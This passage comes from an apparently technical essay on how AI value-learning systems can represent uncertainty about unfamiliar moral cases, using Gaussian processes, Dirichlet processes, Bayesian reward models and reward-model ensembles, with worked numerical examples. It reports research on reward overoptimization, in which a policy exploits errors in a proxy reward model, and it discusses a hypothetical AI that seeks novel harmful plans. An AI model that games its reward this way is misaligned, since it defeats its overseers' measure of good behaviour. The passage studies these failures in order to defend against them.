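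A defender of principles can answer that the original principle was badly worded, and that a better version, on which borrowers should return things to their rightful owners, deals with the stolen book. The particularist expects exceptions to the new version too. For example, pleasure usually counts in an action's favour, but a torturer's pleasure seems to make torture worse. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own model. Parents may usually put their own child first, but a parent chaperoning a school trip owes all the children equal care, so a fixed weight on kin would give the wrong answer in that case.

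In the formula for lying, particularists can be read, roughly, as expecting τ to be large for most features. If so, a system can estimate τ separately for each feature from the settings people have judged, without first settling the philosophical dispute. τ may be large for lying, since bluffing is part of poker, but it is probably very small for killing for sport. Dancy himself allows that some features may always count the same way, and causing gratuitous pain to an unwilling victim is a plausible candidate. Particularism therefore gives the system little reason to doubt that killing the settlers is wrong.

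It also doesn't offer much support for the widening rule. The stolen book is an everyday case, so if features often change their effect, a system should be less sure about familiar cases too. Distance matters only because an unfamiliar case is likely to contain more features that could change the effect of the others.

### What Delphi learned from everyday judgments

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi in 2021 to test whether a model could learn morality mainly from examples. They trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, made mostly by educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of the project, reports that Delphi matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time on situations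 from the same collection that were held out of training. GPT-4, given no examples, matched them 79.5% of the time.

Delphi also handled changes of context well. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 such situations by adding details to simpler ones. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and matched them 74.5% of the time when the size of the shift also counted. A model can therefore learn that a detail changes a verdict without anyone giving it a principle, at least for everyday actions.

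Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgments, was less reliable on less familiar cases. It called eating with the left hand in India normal, although people there consider it offensive. It also rejected 1.3% of about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, most often when the group was defined by wealth or class. It rejected only 0.2% when the statements said the group "should have" the right, so some of the errors may have come from treating a moral claim as a description of the world.

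Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi sometimes got questions wrong that people rarely would, such as whether "performing genocide" is acceptable "if it creates jobs". The question is unusual, but anyone with a firm principle against mass killing can answer it at once. Delphi's good record on everyday cases evidently did not mean that it had such a principle and could apply it reliably. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, ask whether models trained in this way learn any consistent higher-level principles.

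Jiang and colleagues then built a version that combined Delphi's verdicts with ten explicit moral rules, such as "do not kill". It broke each situation into parts, judged them separately and looked for the overall verdict with the fewest contradictions. Adding the rules raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions from Delphi's public demo, which its training examples did not cover, but lowered it by 2.0% on more familiar, ordinary situations. Delphi is old, and current models would probably not make its mistake about genocide.

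### Can a system tell which principles carry over?

A system has good reason to trust a principle in an unfamiliar case if the principle has held across many different settings. Developers can test this by holding out whole settings, for example by training a system on everything except medical cases, testing it on those, and then doing the same for business, family life and war. Holding out random cases is a weaker test, because cases similar to each test case remain in the training data. The usual evaluations are unlikely to help much. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that the evaluations focused mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

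Passing such tests justifies only limited confidence. Suppose a principle has held in all n settings tested, and the system began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. The probability that the principle fails in the next setting is then 1/(n + 2), which is about 8% after ten settings and 1% after a hundred. These figures again assume that the next setting is of the same kind as the earlier ones.

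The system also has to determine whether the principle applies. It might be 99% sure that making a creature suffer for entertainment is wrong but only 50% sure that the teddy bears can suffer. It should then be only about 50% sure that the plan is wrong under this principle. Almost all the remaining doubt is about the bears' minds, so more human judgments about cruelty would not reduce it. If the system reported only a single figure for moral uncertainty, its developers would not see where the doubt came from and might pay for thousands of new human judgments instead of hiring a neuroscientist to study the bears.

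Exceptions to a principle are harder to check for. The system can ask whether any new feature of a case affects the reason for the principle. It has good grounds to ignore which planet the settlers are on, because people don't treat the place of a killing as an excuse. But the bears have human brain tissue and a mind designed for sale, and no familiar case shows how either feature affects a principle about pets or products.

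## Gaussian processes and other priors that widen with distance

Designers can choose a prior that makes a value-learning system less certain about cases further from those humans have judged. Under such a prior, similar cases probably have similar scores, so a verdict on one case is strong evidence about nearby cases and weak evidence about distant ones. The best-known prior of this kind is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and a variance at every point.

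Imagine a function f that gives each possible action a moral score, around −1 for a typical wrong and around +1 for a typical good deed. Before it has seen any verdicts, a system might treat each score as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the draws were independent, a verdict on one action would reveal nothing about any other. A Gaussian process links them. It gives the scores of any finite set of actions a joint normal distribution, and a similarity measure called a kernel sets the covariance between each pair. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel

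k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance between x and x′. The scores of two actions have a covariance of 0.61 if the actions are one unit apart and 0.01 if they are three units apart.

Once people have judged some cases, Bayes' rule gives a new normal distribution for the score of any other case x*. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, the standard textbook, derive its mean and variance:

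mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

Here y lists the verdicts, K holds the kernel values between the judged cases, k* holds the kernel values between the new case and each judged one, σ² is the variance of the noise in the verdicts, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the verdicts. The variance is the prior variance minus a term for how much the judged cases reduce uncertainty about the new one.

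### One judged case

Suppose people have labelled only one case, a murder, as "wrong" (−1), and the noise variance is 0.1. The matrices are then single numbers, so the mean is −k/1.1 and the variance is 1 − k²/1.1, where k is the kernel value between the new case and the murder.

| Distance from the murder | Mean | Variance | Chance that the score is below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.91 | 0.09 | 99.9% |
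| 1 | −0.55 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 55% |
| 3 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 50% |

The variance rises with distance, as the widening rule requires. But it doesn't depend on the verdict y, which appears only in the formula for the mean. If people had called the murder right, the variances would be the same. If two people had judged it, the variance at distance 0 would be 0.05 whether they agreed or disagreed. The widening comes from the kernel and the positions of the judged cases. It can't be evidence that moral questions get harder with distance, because the designers assumed that when they chose the kernel.

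An exercise in the textbook's second chapter, *Regression*, asks readers to prove that a new observation can never increase the variance at any point. This is an odd property for a moral learner. Someone who had seen people condemn fifty thefts and then approve of a very similar one might reasonably become less sure about theft, whereas a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and fixed noise would become more sure.

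In practice, engineers rarely keep the kernel fixed. They usually give it a length-scale, which is roughly how far one must move before the score can change much, and replace d with d divided by the length-scale. At distance 1 from the murder, the variance is 0.19 with a length-scale of 3, 0.67 with a length-scale of 1 and almost 1.00 with a length-scale of 0.3. They can then pick the length-scale and noise level that make the observed verdicts most probable, so the verdicts do influence the width indirectly. Rasmussen and Williams show this on data they generated with a length-scale of 1. That value made the data clearly more probable than 0.3 or 3 did. With a length-scale of 0.3, the model fitted almost every wiggle as real, and with 3 it attributed much of the variation to noise.

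The same method can learn a separate weight for each feature, so that distance depends mostly on the features that matter. But verdicts cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never varied across the judged cases, so the width of the range for the teddy bears depends on the weight the designers first gave to a capacity to suffer.

### Why an unprecedented atrocity scores zero

Far from the data, the posterior mean returns to the prior mean. If the massacre of the settlers is three units from the judged murder because of its scale and setting, the system scores it −0.01, which is almost neutral and far better than the murder's score. A system that picked the action with the highest mean would choose the massacre over a petty theft that scored −0.2.

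The variance isn't an adequate warning either, because it levels off at the prior variance far from the judged cases. The range of plausible scores is almost the same at distance 3 as at distance 300. With a prior variance of 1, the system assigns about 95% probability to the score of any remote action being between −2 and 2, which nearly rules out an outcome hundreds of times worse than a murder.

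One remedy is a cautious prior mean. If m(x) is the mean before any verdicts, the formula becomes

mean = m(x*) + k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

where m in the last bracket lists the prior means of the judged cases. The variance doesn't change. With a prior mean of −1 everywhere, an action far from everything people have judged scores close to −1, and the massacre no longer looks acceptable.

A low prior mean also gives low scores to good actions that are unfamiliar. Suppose the one judged case is a rescue, labelled +1. With a prior mean of −1, that rescue scores 0.82, but a similar rescue one unit away scores only 0.10, and another at two units scores −0.75. The system would rate a new vaccine as bad because it is unlike older medicines. In an unforeseen emergency, acting and doing nothing may both be unfamiliar, and a uniformly low prior mean gives no reason to choose between them.

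A prior mean of −1 also expresses a belief. With a variance of 1, the system assigns an 84% probability to a remote action being wrong, although nobody has given it evidence for that. If the designers' actual concern is the harm a mistake could do, they can keep a neutral prior mean and have the system subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each action's estimated value when it chooses. With a multiple of 1, the massacre scores −1.01. This penalizes new vaccines in much the same way, but it keeps the system's belief about what is right separate from its caution.

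Designers could also supply the missing data. Lee, Choi and Oh point out that systems that learn from demonstrations often lack information about low-reward regions, since experts seldom go there. They add demonstrations of what not to do and use a variant of the Gaussian process that learns from both good and bad demonstrations. This should help with atrocities that someone thinks to include. The model's estimate for an atrocity far from every negative example would still return to the prior mean.

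### Linear kernels and principles

With a different kernel, the system can stay sure that something is wrong at any distance. Let x be the number of people an action kills, and suppose the judged murder killed one. The squared exponential kernel gives an action that kills four people a mean of −0.01, because it is three units away. A linear kernel, k(x, x′) = xx′, amounts to assuming that the score is wx for some unknown weight w. The same verdict and noise then give these results:

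| People killed | Mean | Variance | Chance that the score is below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.91 | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| 2 | −1.82 | 0.36 | 99.9% |
| 3 | −2.73 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 4 | −3.64 | 1.45 | 99.9% |

The variance now grows without limit, but the mean and the standard deviation grow in proportion, so the system remains confident that killing is wrong and is uncertain only about how bad the action is. This seems a much better way to extrapolate judgments about killing.

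With a linear kernel, however, the variance depends on the size of the features, and distance from the judged cases matters only indirectly. An action that kills nobody has x = 0, so the system gives it a score of exactly 0 with no uncertainty, even if it makes thousands of creatures suffer. A linear kernel is also a bad assumption wherever more of something is good only up to a point.

Rasmussen and Williams describe a way to combine the two kernels. They model the score as a weighted sum of chosen features plus a Gaussian process for the residual. Far from every judged case, the variance is the Gaussian process's prior variance plus the variance from uncertainty about the weights.

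In moral cases, one feature could represent killing unwilling people and another making a manufactured creature suffer. Suppose the judged cases have fixed the weight on killing at −10, give or take 0.5, but none has had the second feature, so its weight is still at its prior of 0, give or take 5. If the variance of the Gaussian process is 1, the massacre gets a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.1. The bears, at the same distance, get a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. The system is therefore nearly certain about the massacre and very unsure about the bears. A squared exponential kernel alone could not produce this difference.

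The result depends on whether someone has listed the suffering of manufactured creatures as a feature. Without that feature, the bears get a standard deviation of 1, the same as any harmless new case. Still, this kind of prior comes closest to reconciling the widening rule with confidence in general principles, because distance widens the range only for the part of the score that the principles don't explain.

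### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two actions is better than to give each a score. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) put a Gaussian process prior on hidden scores and learn the scores only from comparisons. If a person's impression of each score contains independent normal noise with variance σ², the probability that the person prefers A to B is Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / √(2σ²)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Like the Bradley-Terry formula, this converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference.

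The exact posterior is no longer normal, so they use a Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable set of scores and fits a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature there. The prediction for a new pair is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2σ² + V))

where μ_A and μ_B are the posterior means and V is the variance of the difference between the scores. As in Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, a larger variance pulls the prediction towards 50%, but V measures missing evidence rather than disagreement among judges.

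V also depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. Suppose two versions of the teddy bear plan are 0.2 units apart and far from every judged case. Each score has a variance of about 1, but with the squared exponential kernel their difference has a variance of only 0.04. The system is very uncertain whether either plan is acceptable but fairly sure that they are about equally good. If it reported only its confidence about which option was better, nobody would learn that both were far from every case humans have judged.

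Comparisons depend only on the differences between scores, so a constant prior mean, even a cautious one, has no effect on what the system prefers. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) pick an arbitrary reference case and fix its score at zero by subtracting a term from the kernel. With the squared exponential kernel used above, each case then has a prior variance of 1 − exp(−d²), where d is its distance from the reference case, so the range widens with distance from that case before anyone has made a comparison.

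Bıyık and colleagues note that fixing the reference case's score at zero does not limit which preferences the system can represent. But the choice of reference matters for unfamiliar cases. Their prior mean is zero everywhere, so the predicted score of a case far from all the comparisons returns to that of the reference case. If the reference is an ordinary refund, an unprecedented atrocity gets the same predicted score as a refund. A designer who wanted a cautious system could deliberately choose a murder as the reference, though a harmless novelty would then get the same predicted score as a murder.

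They tested the method on a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf. Ten people each gave eight targets secret scores from 2 to 9 and then answered questions about which of two shots they preferred. The robot had no information about where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shots. For each question, the program chose the most informative pair of shots, meaning a pair for which the person's answer was hard to predict but probably easy for the person to give. After 15 such questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of the person's other choices, compared with 62% for a linear model. People rated its best shot 6.9 out of 9, and the linear model's 3.4.

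The linear model did badly because a linear score is always highest at an extreme of speed or angle, so it could never favour a target in the middle. In the killing example, though, the linear kernel extrapolated well, and together the two results suggest that no one kernel suits every feature. The golf study had only two features, and Bıyık and colleagues say their method becomes computationally demanding when there are many. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the approach to people who can't tell two options apart and to several conflicting scores, both of which are likely in moral judgment.

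### A method that discards its variance

A system can use a Gaussian process and still ignore its uncertainty. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun infer an expert's rewards from the expert's actions. They assume the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the expert is more likely to take better paths but can make mistakes. They then search for the rewards and kernel weights that best explain the demonstrations.

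To make the calculation manageable, the program sets the variance of the rewards to zero, given the rewards it learns at a limited set of points, and predicts the reward of a new situation with the mean alone. The stated justification is that the mean is the most likely value. That is reasonable for imitating an expert, but it removes the variance that the widening rule needs.

In a test on a grid scattered with coloured objects, the rewards the method learned from 16 or more demonstrations led to behaviour about as good as the true rewards did, and they carried over well to new maps. However, the new maps only rearranged objects of the same colours. The true reward was also zero away from the important objects, and zero is the value a Gaussian process with a zero prior mean returns to when it lacks evidence. The test therefore could not show the danger of treating an unknown situation as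 neutral.

Levine and colleagues also penalise large kernel weights so that irrelevant features drop out, which helped the program ignore the distracting colours. In a moral system, the same penalty would tend to remove any feature that never varied in the data, such as a product's capacity to suffer.

### Dirichlet processes and new kinds of case

People often sort new moral cases into kinds, such as theft, fraud and assault. A Dirichlet process gives a system a prior over such groupings. Teh's *Dirichlet Process* defines it as a distribution over distributions, meaning that each draw is itself a probability distribution. It is most useful in mixture models, which can group cases without fixing the number of groups in advance.

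After n cases, the next case starts a new group with probability α/(n + α), where the designers choose α, and joins an existing group of n_k cases with probability n_k/(n + α). With α = 1 and 999 judged cases, the chance of a new group is one in a thousand. This is the chance before the system sees the next case's features, so it is the same for a stolen bicycle as for a semi-sentient bear.

We then use Bayes' rule to update it on the case's features. Suppose all 999 cases are thefts, and their features are normally distributed around a typical theft with a standard deviation of 1. The features of new kinds of cases vary much more, with a standard deviation of 10. Let thefts have a mean score of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and new kinds a mean score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

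| Distance from a typical theft | Chance of a new kind | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | −1.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.9% | −0.99 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 22% | −0.78 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 96% | −0.04 | 1.00 |

The range hardly changes up to distance 3 and then widens abruptly. For many moral cases this seems better than steady widening, because a system that recognises a theft on Titan as a theft has little reason to be less sure about it. But the score for a new kind of case returns to the prior mean, as it does in a Gaussian process, so a new kind of atrocity would again count as neutral.

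More data can make the system slower to recognise a new kind of case. With ten million thefts instead of 999, the chance that a case at distance 5 is of a new kind drops from 96% to 0.2%. This drop is correct if the cases all come from the same source, since about six in ten million ordinary thefts would be at least that unusual. But an AI that searches for clever plans is a different source. Armstrong's chief-executive AI came up with the bears because it was looking for something no company had tried, and a prior based on how often new kinds appear among routine business decisions would badly underestimate the AI's chance of finding one.

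### Bayesian reward models for language

Gaussian processes are hard to use directly on the texts that reward models score. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of judged cases, and with a million cases, the covariance matrix K alone would have a trillion entries. Engineers therefore usually use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, and they treat only part of the network in a Bayesian way.

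*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, distinguishes these Bayesian reward models from models that output a variance directly, like the one Lou and colleagues trained. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes another model that outputs a variance directly. It learns lower variances for comparisons it predicts correctly and higher ones for those it gets wrong, but its variance, too, need not increase far from its training data. A Bayesian reward model instead keeps a distribution over its weights and is uncertain about a text when plausible weights give that text different scores.

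The simplest version is a Bayesian linear head. The language model stays fixed and turns a question and answer into an embedding z, and the score is θᵀz. The weights θ start with a normal prior of mean zero and variance 1/λ. *RewardUQ* gives the uncertainty of the score as

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected answer in each comparison. The factor w is largest when the model finds a comparison close, because a lopsided comparison says little about the exact gap between the scores. *RewardUQ* leaves w out to save computation, so its H depends only on which answers people compared and stays the same whichever one they preferred.

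Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for benefit to customers and one for suffering. People have made 1,000 comparisons in which the answers differed by one unit of benefit but not in suffering. With λ = 1 and without w, H has 1,001 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer with one unit of benefit has an uncertainty of √(1/1001), or 0.03. Adding one unit of suffering raises this to 1.00. The head's uncertainty about the bears is high because nothing in training bore on the weight for suffering. The uncertainty about lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot had the same cause, since nothing in its training bore on the weight for lava.

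This head is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel on embeddings, which has two drawbacks. An embedding of all zeros gets no uncertainty, however strange the text. The uncertainty can't exceed the length of the embedding z divided by √λ, so if the network scales all its embeddings to a similar length, as many do, the range levels off.

Comparisons cause another problem because the two answers in a pair usually respond to the same question. Whatever their embeddings share cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, so the system learns nothing about how the shared part affects the score, even from a thousand comparisons. A single answer's score can therefore look very uncertain even on a topic people have judged many times. To choose between two answers to the same question, the system should use the uncertainty of the difference between their scores, as Chu and Ghahramani do.

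In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) treat more of the network in a Bayesian way. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original network unchanged, and then apply a Laplace approximation to the adapter's weights. The variance of a score has the same form as in the linear head, but the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter's weights replaces z. A text gets a wide range if small, plausible changes to the adapter would change its score a lot.

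They used a large reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues did, and trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on its preferences. A language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and they used the proxy's scores to choose among the answers. Overoptimization occurred when there were enough answers to choose from. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from each score considerably improved the choices. Using several proxies together also worked better than using one, and adding the Laplace variances to them helped further.

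The penalty grew as the proxy chose from more answers, which suggests that the variance was higher for answers that were unlike the training data or that the proxy overrated. Yang and colleagues did not measure distance directly, so the experiment can't distinguish these two explanations. The prompts were ordinary requests, the models were tiny by current standards, and the judge was another model. The results are good evidence that a Bayesian variance can make a reward model harder to exploit, but only weak evidence about how it would behave on strange moral cases.

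Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, stress that such a penalty helps only if the variance tracks the model's actual uncertainty. They warn that the usual training data makes this harder because it gives a slight preference for an answer (51%) the same label as a strong one (99%). They suggest recording how confident each judge was.

### Networks that erase or preserve distance

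A standard, non-Bayesian network can become more confident as a case gets stranger. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. As an input keeps moving in one direction, each unit eventually stays off or stays on, after which the score changes linearly. Suppose the difference between the scores of two actions is t − 1, where t is how far the input has moved. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a preference of 50% at t = 1, 88% at t = 3 and 99.3% at t = 6, even if nobody has judged any case beyond t = 1. Language models rescale their internal values, which limits this growth but doesn't pull the preference back towards 50%.

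A Bayesian head can correct this only if strange cases have unusual embeddings. Training encourages a network to keep distinctions that help predict verdicts, and it may lose the others. If the network in the small example above had dropped the embedding's entry for suffering, the bears would have the same embedding as an ordinary toy, and the head would give them an uncertainty of 0.03. No formula applied to the embedding could recover the difference. *RewardUQ* found that Bayesian heads depended heavily on the underlying model and worked much better on one already trained on human preferences. Such a model probably represents what people care about in familiar cases, but it may not represent what would matter in strange ones.

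Engineers can design a distance-aware network that cannot map unlike cases to the same point. Each layer adds a correction to its input, and a limit on the layer's weights keeps the difference between the corrections for any two inputs to at most a fraction c of the distance between those inputs. The layer therefore multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.1 and ten layers, the final distance is between 0.35 and 2.59 times the original. A Gaussian process on top of such a network will be more uncertain about an input that is far from all the training data.

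The network can only partly correct a poor input distance, because it limits how much distances can change. If the input distance were the share of words that differ, the two kidney operations, one with consent and one without, would start 0.08 apart, and the two thefts, one on Titan and one under the Pacific, would start 1 apart. After ten layers, the operations could be at most 0.22 apart and the thefts at least 0.35. The network would have to treat a gift and an assault as more alike than two versions of the same theft, however many verdicts it learned from. Loosening the limit on changes in distance would let it learn better moral distances, but would also let it erase features that never varied in the cases it learned from.

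The limit does less harm if the starting distances already reflect moral similarity. Designers could start with representations trained on people's ratings of how similar cases are, like the ratings Wynn and colleagues collected, and use the limit to stop later training from destroying that information. The ratings would have to include pairs of cases that differ in features such as the capacity to suffer, even if nobody had yet judged either case.

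## Disagreement among reward models as a measure of uncertainty

In an ensemble, engineers train several reward models on the same human comparisons, have each one score the new case, and treat the spread of the scores as uncertainty. This method needs neither a kernel nor a measure of distance. A Gaussian process, by contrast, grows less certain far from the judged cases because its designers chose a kernel with that property.

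The reasoning resembles KWIK learning, in which a learner abstains when the hypotheses that still fit the evidence disagree. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the same comparisons about equally well but may score a new case differently. Training five times finds five such settings. If the five models agree about refunds but disagree about the teddy bears, the comparisons were probably enough to determine the scores for refunds but not for the teddy bears.

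### Five models and two cases

Suppose five reward models compare a new refund policy with the old one, and also compare the teddy bear plan with carrying on the old business. The scores are invented.

| Model | New refund policy, old policy (raw) | New policy (centred) | Bears, old business (raw) | Bears (centred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1, 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.0, −3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.2, −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5, 3.5 | −1.5 |
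| 3 | −1.4, −2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.0, 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.9, −4.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Standard deviation, first option | 2.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The raw scores are misleading. They vary ten times as much for the refund policy as for the bears, although all five models prefer the new policy by about the same margin. The reason is that comparisons fix only the difference between two answers to the same question. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this as

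r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where x is the question, y is an answer and C(x) is any constant for that question. The scores r and r′ predict exactly the same choices. If each model has its own constant, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless.

Centring removes the constant by subtracting the average of a model's scores for the two options from each of its raw scores. For example, Model 1 gave the refund policies 3.1 and 2.1, which average 2.6, so the new policy's centred score in the table is 0.5. After centring, the standard deviation is 0.06 for refunds and 1.6 for the bears.

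Eisenstein and colleagues centre the scores during training by adding a small penalty proportional to the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), the sum of the scores for the preferred and rejected answers. The penalty pushes that sum towards zero. Shifting all of a model's scores by one fixed amount would not be enough, because the offset can change from question to question. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that any remaining offsets inflate the measured disagreement.

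The average centred score is 0.5 in both cases, so the average gap between the options is 1 and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 73% for both. If the system instead averages the five models' probabilities, the result stays at 73% for refunds but drops to 57% for the bears, because two models give the old business a clearly higher score.

### Making the models differ

Reward models trained in exactly the same way would give the same scores, so their disagreement depends on what engineers vary in training. The simplest thing to vary is the random seed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on identical data, using seeds that changed only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

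Engineers can also train each model on a different random sample of the data, a method called bootstrapping. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each model, so each model learned from about half of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues trained every model on all the data because training on less made the individual models worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes an ensemble of three bootstrapped models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, and treats their disagreement as a sign of out-of-distribution input.

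Training several large models takes a lot of computation, so some ensembles share most of their parameters. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three final layers, or heads, performed about as well as three separate networks. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes giving each member its own adapter as well as its own head. This worked poorly at first because the shared network had not been trained to predict rewards, so the researchers added an initial stage that trained it on some of the comparisons. *RewardUQ* also covers a method that gets different predictions from a single network by randomly masking parts of its embeddings.

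Sharing parameters tends to make the members of an ensemble more alike. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that ordinary adapters gave unsatisfactory estimates of uncertainty, probably for this reason. The paper adds a training term that pushes the adapters' weights apart, but this does not guarantee that the resulting models will disagree about the questions the comparisons did not settle.

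The most expensive option is to vary the pretraining, in which a language model learns from a large body of text before it is trained on any human comparisons. Few teams can afford to repeat pretraining, but several experiments suggest that varying it matters more than varying the seed used afterwards.

### Early tests

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among reward models reveals their mistakes. They used small language models, mainly one with 417 million parameters, and people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In the first experiment, a program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and asked for the human verdict on the one that an ensemble of reward models disagreed about most. After 4,096 verdicts, the ensemble was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

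In a second experiment, Gleave and Irving measured the errors directly by training one model on all the human data and treating its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on some of them, and checked whether each ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were furthest off. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42.

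A correlation of 0.36 is not much use for finding mistakes. If a system flags the half of its cases with the most disagreement, it will catch about 62% of the half with the largest errors, compared with 50% if it flagged cases at random. This estimate assumes that disagreement and error follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling.

The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, even on summaries of news articles, which were outside the training range. So an ensemble can be right about as often as its confidence implies and still be poor at identifying which of its predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained model. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

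Coste and colleagues got better results with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large gold reward model in place of people, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. A language model generated up to 12,500 answers to each question, and they selected the one the ensemble scored highest. When the ensemble's score was the lowest of the five scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, the gold score did not fall as the number of answers grew. It ended about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The plain average of the five scores still led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

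In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened the final answers.

These results may be compatible with Gleave and Irving's. The answer that one model scores highest out of 12,500 probably ranks first partly because the model happened to overrate it, and the other four models are unlikely to have made the same error. Disagreement can reveal such errors even if it predicts errors on ordinary answers poorly.

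Eisenstein and colleagues then separated the effect of pretraining from that of later training. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They trained each model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They used human comparisons for two of the three tasks.

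The 25 models performed almost equally well on familiar data. The largest ones predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when one model picked the best of many new answers, the other models rated its choice lower than it did, especially if they came from a different pretraining run. Two models with different pretraining picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, which supports treating disagreement as a sign of distribution shift.

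Ensembles with varied pretraining were also the most useful for choosing summaries. With the largest models, an even larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the language model before optimization. It scored the chosen summary higher 90.0% of the time when the five reward models had different pretraining, 87.3% when only the later seeds differed, and 85.3% for an average single model.

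### Agreement far from the data

No ensemble in the study eliminated overoptimization. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Training on comparisons of summaries made the model's summaries twice as long. Training for factual accuracy made summaries short and vague, with fewer numbers that could be wrong. The models in each ensemble shared these biases, so averaging their scores did not help.

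Reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, but have never compared any long enough to annoy them. Five models learn from these comparisons that each additional sentence adds 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10 to the score. For a summary with 20 more sentences than any in the data, they add 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.0. The spread has grown 20-fold, but every model gives the overlong summary an 86% to 90% chance of being preferred.

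Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. They therefore recommend studying methods that explicitly represent distance from the training data, such as Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process. An ensemble may become less certain as that distance grows, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

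Ensembles do better when the models' scores outside the data are mostly accidents of training. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a small two-room world where an agent earned a reward for staying in the inner room. The agent that supplied the training examples rarely visited the outer room, and single reward networks often gave spurious high scores to places there. Some new agents trained on a single network earned almost nothing, much less than the original agent. Every new agent trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the original. The networks had no shared pretraining, and their spurious high scores could fall in different places and partly average out.

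### Shared error

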